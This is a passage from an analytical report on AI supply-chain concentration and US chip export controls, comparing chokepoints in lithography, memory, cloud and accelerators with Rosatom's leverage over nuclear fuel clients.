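| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 3,900 | About 7,200 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | At least 8,100 | At least 8,100 |
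| Accelerators | Nvidia (United States) | At least 7,400 | At least 7,400 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | About 1,350 | At least 5,490 |
| Uranium enrichment | Rosatom (Russia) | 3,161 | 3,161 |

Counted by country, every AI stage in the table is more concentrated than enrichment. The gap between the index by firm and the index by country is widest for cloud computing, where eight of the nine biggest companies are American and together have 74% of the market. A customer unhappy with Amazon can move to Microsoft or Google, but a customer worried about Washington gains little from the move. (For enrichment, the table counts Britain, the Netherlands and Germany as one home country, because they supervise Urenco jointly.)

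No country leads at every stage. Ereli writes that the United States and China are the only states that could, in principle, build a complete AI capability without depending on anyone else. That seems too strong for the United States at present, because it relies on Dutch EUV machines and Taiwanese factories.

A company's home country is also only a rough guide to which governments can tell it what to do. TSMC has plants in several countries, and some of ASML's most important components come from the United States.

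### Limits of the index

The result depends heavily on how each market is defined. Five companies sell about 70% of all chipmaking equipment. If their shares were equal, the index for equipment would be around 980, which looks competitive. But a chipmaker that needs an EUV machine from ASML, one of the five, can't use an etching machine from one of the others instead. Akimitsu therefore defines each market as a single step for which buyers have no substitute. This works well for lithography but less well for cloud, where Synergy's figures include ordinary business computing as well as AI.

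The index also doesn't measure spare capacity. Enrichment plants have enough that a customer who loses one supplier can probably find another, but memory supply is much tighter. Revenue from DRAM, the memory used to build high-bandwidth memory, was almost five times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, although the quantity shipped grew by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint data in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Customers now compete to secure supply rather than to negotiate prices, and having three suppliers protects them much less when all three have sold everything they can make. Most of the big new plants will not start production until 2028.

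A high index also doesn't always mean that entry is hard. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has an index of 9,804, higher than any stage in the table except lithography, because China produces about 99% of it. But gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium and zinc, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing refineries handle enough gallium for five times current output. Western refineries would need recovery equipment but no new mine. Entering EUV lithography is far harder, although the two indexes are almost the same.

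Buyers may also have less choice than the number of sellers suggests. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that several competing AI models can depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A ministry might buy from two cloud companies as a precaution, but both may run on Nvidia chips from the same TSMC factory in Taiwan. The second contract would then protect it if one cloud company failed, but not if TSMC stopped production.

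*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* avoids some problems with market shares by instead counting relationships between companies, drawn from more than 13,000 public documents. Of the parts of the network it compares, AI compute and hardware is the most concentrated, with an index equivalent to 540 on the usual scale. This is far below the figures in the table because it is based on companies' links rather than their sales. TSMC ranks furthest upstream. Nvidia has 165 links to companies outside its own cluster in compute, and AMD has the next most, with 48. Concentration has generally risen since the end of 2023, even as more companies have joined the network. The dataset probably understates links between suppliers in Asia, because the documents are mostly in English and the search started from 36 AI developers.

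### Companies that control more than one stage

Google comes closest to Rosatom's structure, with its own accelerators, cloud business, Gemini models, search engine and phones. Marciniak explains that this kind of integration makes it costly for customers to switch once they have adapted their data, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products, even if each product has competitors.

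Google designs its own chips, but TSMC manufactures them, and SK hynix says that both Google and Amazon have chosen its HBM3E high-bandwidth memory for their designs. Similarly, Amazon and Microsoft have their own chips, which give them more bargaining power with Nvidia and some protection against it, but they still need the same factories, packaging and memory.

Some AI developers have moved into cloud services. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI this year, has 3% of the cloud market, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has 2%. Both appeared in Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026.

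Nvidia has extended its control through CUDA, a set of programming tools that it has offered since 2007 and that work only with its own chips. Developers have built a great deal of AI software on these tools. CUDA makes it harder to change suppliers, somewhat as the shape of a VVER fuel assembly does, because the customer first has to adapt to a different design. But switching is easier than with nuclear fuel, because developers can change software without a regulator's approval and popular AI programming frameworks already run on several makes of chip.

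Nvidia also finances some of its customers, which critics call circular financing when the money returns to Nvidia as sales. The best-known case is OpenAI. Early in 2026, reports described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in the company, but Nvidia's chief executive said this had never been a commitment. Another report put the deal then under negotiation at roughly $20 billion. Russia also helps Rosatom's clients pay, but it does so by lending to governments, which have to repay the loan whether or not the reactor makes money. Nvidia buys shares in private companies, so if a customer fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a buyer. The financing can still influence which chips a developer buys, especially if the developer would struggle to raise the money elsewhere.

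Chip manufacturers have also integrated. TSMC controls fabrication and most advanced packaging, and makes the bottom layer of SK hynix's newest memory stacks. Samsung makes that layer in its own factory, using a four-nanometre process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Samsung is unusual in making both memory and advanced processors, which probably helped it catch up with SK hynix. Its integration gave buyers a stronger second supplier.

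New factories in the United States change where companies make chips more than who makes them. TSMC owns the advanced plants in Arizona, so building more of them doesn't change its market share or the index by firm. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The plants give the United States some protection against a war or blockade around Taiwan. A third country gets that protection too, but it gains no additional supplier and comes to rely more on the United States, which is already home to the leading accelerator and cloud companies.

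### How separate monopolies limit each other

An accelerator needs its parts in fixed proportions. A Blackwell accelerator combines two processor dies with eight stacks of memory in one package, so the number that can be built is

accelerators = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ 8, packages)

If suppliers can provide two million dies, packaging for one million accelerators and six million memory stacks, and each accelerator needs eight stacks, only 750,000 accelerators can be built. Extra dies would not raise that number. Each supplier can therefore limit the output of the whole chain, but none earns much from its own part unless all the others deliver theirs.

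Mutual dependence gives each monopolist a reason to keep supplying the others. ASML sells its EUV machines to only a handful of chipmakers, so if it refused to supply TSMC, it would lose its largest customer and the revenue from servicing machines already in TSMC's plants. TSMC couldn't expand without ASML, but it could delay orders or help a competitor of ASML. Nvidia would suffer from any halt at TSMC, and both Nvidia and the American government would press hard for production to resume. Rosatom has no comparable partner, so if Moscow ordered it to stop supplying a client, no independent company at another stage would lose enough to resist.

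Companies also reduce their exposure by supporting a second supplier where they can. According to 권, the market research firm TrendForce found that SK hynix's newest memory, HBM4, took longer than expected to pass customers' tests because of a problem with its data signals. Samsung had begun shipping its own HBM4 in February, so buyers had another source, which they would not have if ASML ran into a similar problem.

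A chain of separate monopolists tends to charge more and sell less than one company that owns the whole chain, as the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950. Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of a product at price P, and making it costs nothing. An integrated monopolist earns most by charging 50 and selling 50 units. If one company instead supplies another, the upstream company does best by charging 50 for its part. The downstream company adds its own margin to that cost, charges 75 and sells only 25 units. Their combined profit is 1,875, compared with 2,500 for the integrated company. Real suppliers can avoid some of this loss with long-term contracts that fix quantities as well as prices. The effect may partly explain why a client can get a better price from an integrated vendor such as Rosatom than from a consortium.

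The mutual restraint among AI suppliers works best against a halt that would hurt all of them. It protects a single small country much less, because refusing to serve it would do the suppliers little harm. ASML and TSMC cannot easily single out such a country, since they sell to other companies and cutting their output would affect customers everywhere. Nvidia and the large cloud companies, all of them American, are closer to the final customer and can refuse one buyer while still serving the rest.

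## State power over private chip and cloud firms

Russia owns Rosatom, but no government owns Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft, and Taiwan's government holds only about 6% of TSMC. A state that wants to use these companies against a foreign customer has to rely on jurisdiction, its legal authority over a company, product or technology.

A state seems able to stop a sale about as well through jurisdiction as through ownership. When Russia restricted enriched uranium exports to the United States in 2024, it used export licences, not its position as owner. Laws can also apply to companies in which a state has no stake. American law governs much of what TSMC may sell, though Moscow has no say over Westinghouse's contracts.

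State ownership of a supplier is more useful for promoting a sale than for blocking one. Russia can have Rosatom build a plant for little profit and can lend the client most of the money. The United States can forbid Nvidia to sell chips to Bangladesh, but it has no easy way to make Nvidia offer them, let alone at a low price.

### The foreign direct product rule

American export law covers goods that leave the United States, as well as foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up enough of their value, usually more than 25%. An accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia could meet neither test, since it never enters the United States and may contain few American parts.

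The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by bringing a product under American law if its makers used certain American tools. Suppose a British company designs an accelerator, TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan and a Malaysian data centre buys it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, would have jurisdiction if the chip met three conditions:

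1. The chip is powerful enough. The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
2. The chip is the direct product of listed American software or technology, or it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product.
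3. The rule covers the chip's destination. Since January 2025 it has covered the whole world.

The second condition covers nearly every advanced chip, because engineers design these chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence and every leading-edge factory needs American equipment.

A chip that meets all three conditions is subject to American law wherever it is. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on a separate list of destinations and buyers, which has included Malaysia since 19 November 2026. The British designer, the Taiwanese factory and the Malaysian buyer would need Washington's permission even if they had never dealt with an American.

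TSMC follows US export controls because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine violators or bar American companies from supplying them. A chip factory that lost its American spare parts, software updates and service engineers would soon have trouble operating.

The US foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but Washington first showed how much the rule let it do in May 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote it to cover chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, accounting for about 14% of its revenue. The change forced TSMC, in which the US government owned no stake, to stop taking Huawei's orders that month and to stop deliveries in September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021.

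But Washington offered Huawei no clear way to regain access to the chips. It wanted to weaken Huawei whatever the company did, whereas leverage requires a demand that the buyer can meet.

### From China to the whole world

BIS applied the same method to all of China on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), those controls covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement for chips to more than forty other countries, including the Gulf states, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

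In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended U.S. export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have large equipment makers and controls of their own, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in January 2025, would have gone much further. It sorted the world into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, which could buy chips almost freely. Tier 3 was Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and Belarus. Tier 2 was everyone else, including Switzerland, Israel, India and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Turkey, Bangladesh, Hungary and Egypt, which have all ordered Russian reactors, were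 also in Tier 2.

Each Tier 2 country would have had a cap of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could have doubled its cap by giving Washington certain government-to-government assurances. This looks like leverage in the full sense, because a government could have gotten more chips by changing its conduct. Large cloud companies could have applied for a separate status that let them build in Tier 2 countries without using up the local cap, if they kept most of their capacity in Tier 1.

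A company's tier depended on its ultimate parent. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, that it would not enforce it, so there is no evidence of how many governments would have made concessions in return for a higher cap. The Trump administration complained that the rule had relegated dozens of friendly countries to second-class status.

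### Selling to China, and stopping, and selling

American policy on sales to China has changed direction several times.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required for Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800, designed to stay under the limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Nvidia writes off billions of dollars of stock |
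| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15% of revenue for the government | Chinese officials discourage companies from buying |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed case by case, with a 25% charge | Beijing delays import approval |

In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a second limit. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip previously available in China.

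A seller's H200 exports to China may not exceed half the volume it ships to American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, put the figure at about 890,000.

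The applicant must also certify that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers. IFP doubts that newly made H200s could meet this test. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is more than twice as fast, the United States would give up about 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China received.

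Washington had a reason besides revenue to allow chip sales to China. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. If a Russian official had said this about Rosatom's clients, it would have caused an uproar.

The Chinese government seems to have understood the offer the same way. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, but Beijing was slow to approve the imports, and by early March Nvidia had halted production after making about 250,000. Later that month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that approval had come and production would restart.

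Beijing's caution about importing Nvidia's H200 chips limited China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative supplier, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and that its best chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. If Beijing had wanted only to maximize computing power, it would have let the H200s in freely. It presumably judged that a ready supply of foreign chips now would slow the development of a domestic supplier.

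American critics draw the opposite lesson from the same gap. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the controls should stay because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. IAPS adds that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips once they are in China, so some of the computing power will reach the military. Nvidia, by contrast, has long argued that refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. The history of enrichment gives that argument some support, since doubts about American supply in the 1970s helped customers justify building their own plants. But Huawei was already building its own accelerators before 2022, so the controls can't be the reason it started.

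### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could buy fewer chips could more easily rent them in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally serve a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy the same chips.

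Megaspeed, a Singapore company, spent billions of dollars on Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that until November such centres could legally provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of other laws.

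BIS released its response on 16 November, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later.

Under the first, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

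The second adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is American are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

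The third makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a chip designed in one of the affected countries is outside the controls. The fourth formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS therefore already has jurisdiction over the chips and doesn't need to extend it before threatening a new country.

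#### How many chips is 12,000,000?

"Significant" computing power means more than 12,000,000 TPP. To convert this into chips, multiply each chip's speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits per operation, then divide the threshold by the result. The H200 performs 989.5 teraflops at 16 bits, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a data-centre company's blog post:

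989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) gives up to 10 petaflops at 4 bits for the first Blackwell chips. Glenn K. Lockwood's public notes on supercomputing hardware list 35 petaflops at 4 bits for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, without the compression that Nvidia counts in its headline figure.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips that reach the threshold |
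|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | About 760 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 300 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | About 86 |

Nvidia sells both newer chips in racks of 72, so the threshold is a little over four racks of Blackwells or just over one rack of Rubins. The number of chips needed to reach it will keep falling with each new generation unless BIS raises the threshold.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is a small amount of computing for an AI developer. At 16 bits, it equals 750,000 teraflops. A cluster that size, running for 90 days at 40% of its peak speed, would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI probably needed to train GPT-4 in 2022. BIS says the rule is needed to stop Chinese companies from training or running advanced models. A threshold this low makes more sense as a limit on running models than on training the best ones. It probably also makes evasion harder, since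 a customer would have to spread its work across many small sites, and BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that work as a single network.

The rule still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Rosatom has no power quite like this. It can refuse to send the next batch of fuel, but a client that already has its fuel doesn't need Moscow's permission to choose who uses the electricity.

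#### What Washington wants from South-East Asia

BIS also threatened governments. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and would consider imposing import restrictions and new licence requirements on them and lowering their status in the export control system. This comes close to a textbook threat, because the other state can meet the demand and the penalty would hurt it.

Malaysia has a good deal to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS released the rule, the government told the country's data centres to comply. It had already acted once under American pressure. In July 2025, days after reports that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, it began requiring a permit to move American AI chips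 out of the country. Complying does the Malaysian state little harm, although some Malaysian companies could lose their best customers.

Singapore promised to act against companies that break its laws and called itself a "trusted international business hub" (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). But its ministries also said they were negotiating with the Americans over access for Singapore companies. Its home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with its own investigations into chip sales.

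Neither response proves much yet, because the rule is less than three weeks old. A fair test would be whether the two governments now inspect their data centres more strictly than they otherwise would have. Enforcement is also hard. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Nvidia will require cloud companies based outside the United States to use software that checks where its chips are. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That isn't accurate enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, and a chip's location doesn't reveal who is renting it.

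The exemption for American buyers may matter more in the long run. Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google avoid the licensing that local operators face. A local company that can't get a licence can still rent from one of the three. The rule therefore pushes countries to rent chips from companies under direct American jurisdiction instead of owning them, which makes their access easier to cut off.

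### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is the nearest US equivalent to Rosatom's package. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which must cover chips and servers, cloud services and networking, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The companies also name the countries they want to sell to, specify who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they want.

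The Commerce Department, after consulting other agencies, chooses which packages get priority. A chosen package can receive loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The companies must still comply with export licensing rules.

| | Rosatom's package | AI Exports Program |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | One state corporation | A consortium of private companies |
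| Finance | Usually a Russian state loan for most of the cost, or Rosatom's own investment | Federal loans, guarantees or insurance, decided case by case |
| Basis | Treaty between governments | Commercial contracts and export licences |
| Life of the equipment | 60 years or more | Perhaps five years for the chips |

The programme has been slow to produce results. The Commerce Department opened it in October 2025 by asking the public what a package should contain. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American officials announced an addition that would bring partner countries' companies into the packages. During those months, the big American deals abroad came from governments negotiating directly, mostly in the Gulf.

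Supporters can point to Rosatom, which won customers largely through its financing. Chinese companies could do the same with AI if nobody else offers poorer countries a complete system. The programme's stated aim in the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

For the buyer, this replaces one possible dependence with another. It may still be a better deal than a Russian reactor, because the chips wear out or become outdated in a few years and the buyer can change supplier each time it replaces them. Its data, software and trained staff will make switching harder, however.

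The American side also has a practical objection, which is that manufacturers can't make enough chips for the customers they already have. Memory is in short supply, and IFP reports that demand for TSMC's most advanced production lines was about three times their capacity. A loan for a package doesn't create any more chips, so the foreign client may find itself behind American customers, as utilities abroad did in 1974, when the Atomic Energy Commission ran out of enrichment to sell. The rule on H200 sales already puts American customers first, though it applies only to sales to China and Macau.

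Subsidy is another weak point. Companies as rich as Microsoft and Nvidia can finance profitable sales themselves, so cheap federal credit matters mostly for countries where a sale would be unprofitable. Russia has been willing to accept a poor return in those countries, but it isn't clear that Congress would do so for long.

The reversals described above also make American promises look short-lived. A Malaysian company that planned a data centre in 2024 would have faced a country cap in January 2025, no cap in May and a licence requirement in November 2026. Russia has been more predictable, and kept delivering reactor fuel even to governments that were arming Ukraine.

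### What the Gulf gave for its chips

The Gulf states are the best test of whether American control of chips produces concessions. They have needed licences since October 2023, they wanted the chips badly, and enough of the bargaining became public to compare what the US government asked for with what it got.

The first demand on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), was to break with Chinese technology. American officials and members of Congress had objected to its Chinese connections. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In early 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement backed by both governments.

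G42 made the clearest concession in the record. It gave up suppliers and investments, and its chief executive cited access to American technology as the reason.

The second demand was for investment, and in March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. During President Trump's visit in May, the two governments announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. The UAE also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Export licences then stalled for months while, according to American press reports, the commerce secretary waited for the Emirati investments to be finalised.

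In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips each for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, on condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. Even at the rating of the first Blackwells, 35,000 chips come to 1.4 billion TPP, so each company's limit was nearly twice the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for its entire country.

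The investment pledge is weaker evidence than the break with China. Gulf sovereign funds were already buying heavily into American technology, so part of the $1.4 trillion would presumably have come anyway. A ten-year pledge is also easy to make and hard to check. The Emiratis had bargaining power too, because American AI companies wanted their cheap energy and plentiful capital.

In an earlier negotiation, in 2021, the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters, partly because Washington wanted it to remove Huawei from its mobile phone network. Replacing a national network would have been expensive and would have offended Beijing. The UAE later agreed to replace one company's servers, which was much cheaper. Both outcomes fit the rule that a buyer gives way when it expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. They also suggest that chips give Washington power over a client's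 AI policy and closely related matters, but not necessarily over its foreign policy in general.

Russia's record with Rosatom contains no case as clear as that of G42. The nearest is Bushehr, where Iran refused to stop enriching uranium. But Washington asked much less of G42 than Moscow may have asked of Iran.

### Taiwan, the Netherlands and China

Other governments have tried to use their own positions in the chain, with mixed results.

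Taiwan has rarely used its position in chipmaking as an open threat. It did so in September 2025, when it announced that exports of 47 semiconductor-related products to South Africa would need prior approval, starting 60 days later. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave Pretoria, a move that Taiwan blamed on Chinese pressure. Two days later Taiwan suspended the measure because South Africa had asked for talks.

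Taiwan's threat led to a negotiation but not a reversal. The threat was probably weak, because South Africa imports few chips directly from Taiwan, and servers containing Taiwanese chips can reach South Africa through many other countries. To single out one distant country, Taiwan would need a tool as far-reaching as the American rule.

The Dutch government controls exports of ASML's lithography machines, but it has used this power largely at the urging of the United States. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and a licence to export one lapsed in 2019 after American lobbying. In 2023 the Dutch extended controls to the most advanced machines of the previous generation. China was one of ASML's biggest markets, and the company's managers repeatedly said that the restrictions went too far.

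Like the United States in its action against Huawei, the Netherlands is denying China equipment without demanding anything in return. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has had to produce advanced chips with older machines, at higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. If China succeeds, the Dutch controls will have helped to create ASML's first competitor in this technology, though perhaps only by speeding up something that would have happened anyway.

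China has had more success with its own controls. It began licensing exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, a day after the US government announced new chip controls. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries were short of magnets, and some stopped production lines.

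The United States retaliated in May by restricting chip-design software and other goods. After talks in London in June, Beijing agreed to speed up its licences, and Washington lifted the May restrictions. In July it also allowed H20 sales again, and Lutnick linked that decision to the magnets. If that is right, China used a chokepoint to weaken an American chip control that was older than the dispute. But Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied Trump on the H20 just before the decision, so the magnets may not have been the only reason for it.

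China also copied the American method of controlling exports from other countries. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value or if the goods were made with Chinese rare earth technology. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the rule for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

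In September 2025 the Dutch government took control powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen whose chips are in most cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, car factories began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch suspended their order. The chips were cheap and technically simple, but they gave China leverage because carmakers could not approve replacements fast enough. Slow approval also prevents VVER operators from changing fuel suppliers quickly.

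### How companies shape the rules

Private companies can resist a government in ways that Rosatom probably cannot. Nvidia designed three successive chips to stay just within American limits. It publicly attacked the Diffusion Rule before the Biden administration had published it, and Jensen Huang pressed Trump in person to allow sales to China.

Companies have little chance of stopping a control in court, because American law exempts export control rules from most judicial review. They have to persuade officials instead, and there are signs that they succeed. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to Introl, just under the January 2026 limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. BIS named the chip in its guidance, so it seems to have set the limit to fit an existing product. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* argues that the January decision favours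 Nvidia and AMD over smaller chipmakers.

The November rule shows the limits of this influence. BIS (2026) stated, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

The large American cloud companies have done well under US chip export rules because the exemption for American buyers leaves most of the paperwork to their foreign competitors. The Russian state bears the cost of using Rosatom for foreign policy, but in the United States the cost falls on private companies. They have every reason to pass it on, often to foreign operators that have no lobbyists in Washington.

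Lobbying also affects how seriously a buyer should take an American threat. China is a large market, so it can expect Nvidia to argue on its behalf. Nvidia has much less reason to lobby for Bangladesh or Kazakhstan. The November rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and a Malaysian data-centre operator has the same right to comment as Amazon.

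## What a cut-off does to owned chips and to rented computing

Export controls stop future deliveries. A country's immediate loss under an embargo depends on what it has already bought and who runs it.

In a hypothetical country, three government offices use AI to read documents. The tax office owns 1,000 accelerators in its own building. The health ministry rents 1,000 from an American cloud company. The education ministry has no chips and pays an American developer for each request it sends to the developer's model. The US government then forbids American companies to serve customers in the country.

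The tax office is unaffected on Tuesday because its chips need no yearly reload. The health ministry loses its computing as soon as the cloud company closes its account, and the education ministry loses access to its model the same way.

| | Owns chips | Rents computing | Buys access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops at once | New chips, repairs and updates | All processing, and perhaps access to stored data | The model |
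| Stock cover | Years | None | None |
| What a replacement requires | Chips from another maker | A provider outside American control with chips to spare | Another model, and time to test it |

For reactor fuel, the exposed period was the time needed to switch suppliers minus the time that fuel stocks would last. A renter of computing has no stock, so its exposed period is the whole switching time.

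Rented computing is therefore more like Akkuyu, the Turkish plant that Rosatom owns, than like a reactor the client has bought. But the renter is in a weaker position than Turkey. Rosatom can't move Akkuyu out of Turkey, whereas the chips the health ministry rents may already be abroad. Even if they are in the ministry's own capital, the cloud company controls them remotely. While chips are scarce, the company can also rent them to someone else within days, so it loses little by cutting off a small customer.

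Advanced AI companies rent computing too. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use chips rented from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. But they are under the same government as their providers, unlike the health ministry.

### How fast an owner falls behind

The tax office still loses something, because the rest of the world keeps buying chips. If an owner starts with a share s of world compute and can buy no more, its share after t years is

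s × (1 − f)^t ÷ g^t

where f is the fraction of its chips that fail each year and g is the factor by which world compute grows each year. Suppose an owner has 10% of world compute, loses a tenth of its chips each year, and world compute doubles annually. After two years its share is 10% × 0.81 ÷ 4, or about 2%.

The world's stock of AI computing capacity has recently grown faster than doubling each year. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reported an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the stock had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. More recently, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023.

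The growth of the stock can be worked out from the growth of additions. If the stock at the end of 2024 counts as one unit, it was three units a year later, so 2025 added two. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, 2026 adds five units and 2027 adds 12.5, so the stock reaches 8 units at the end of 2026 and 20.5 at the end of 2027. That makes g about 2.6 in 2027 and close to 2.5 after that. The shortage of memory chips could push g lower.

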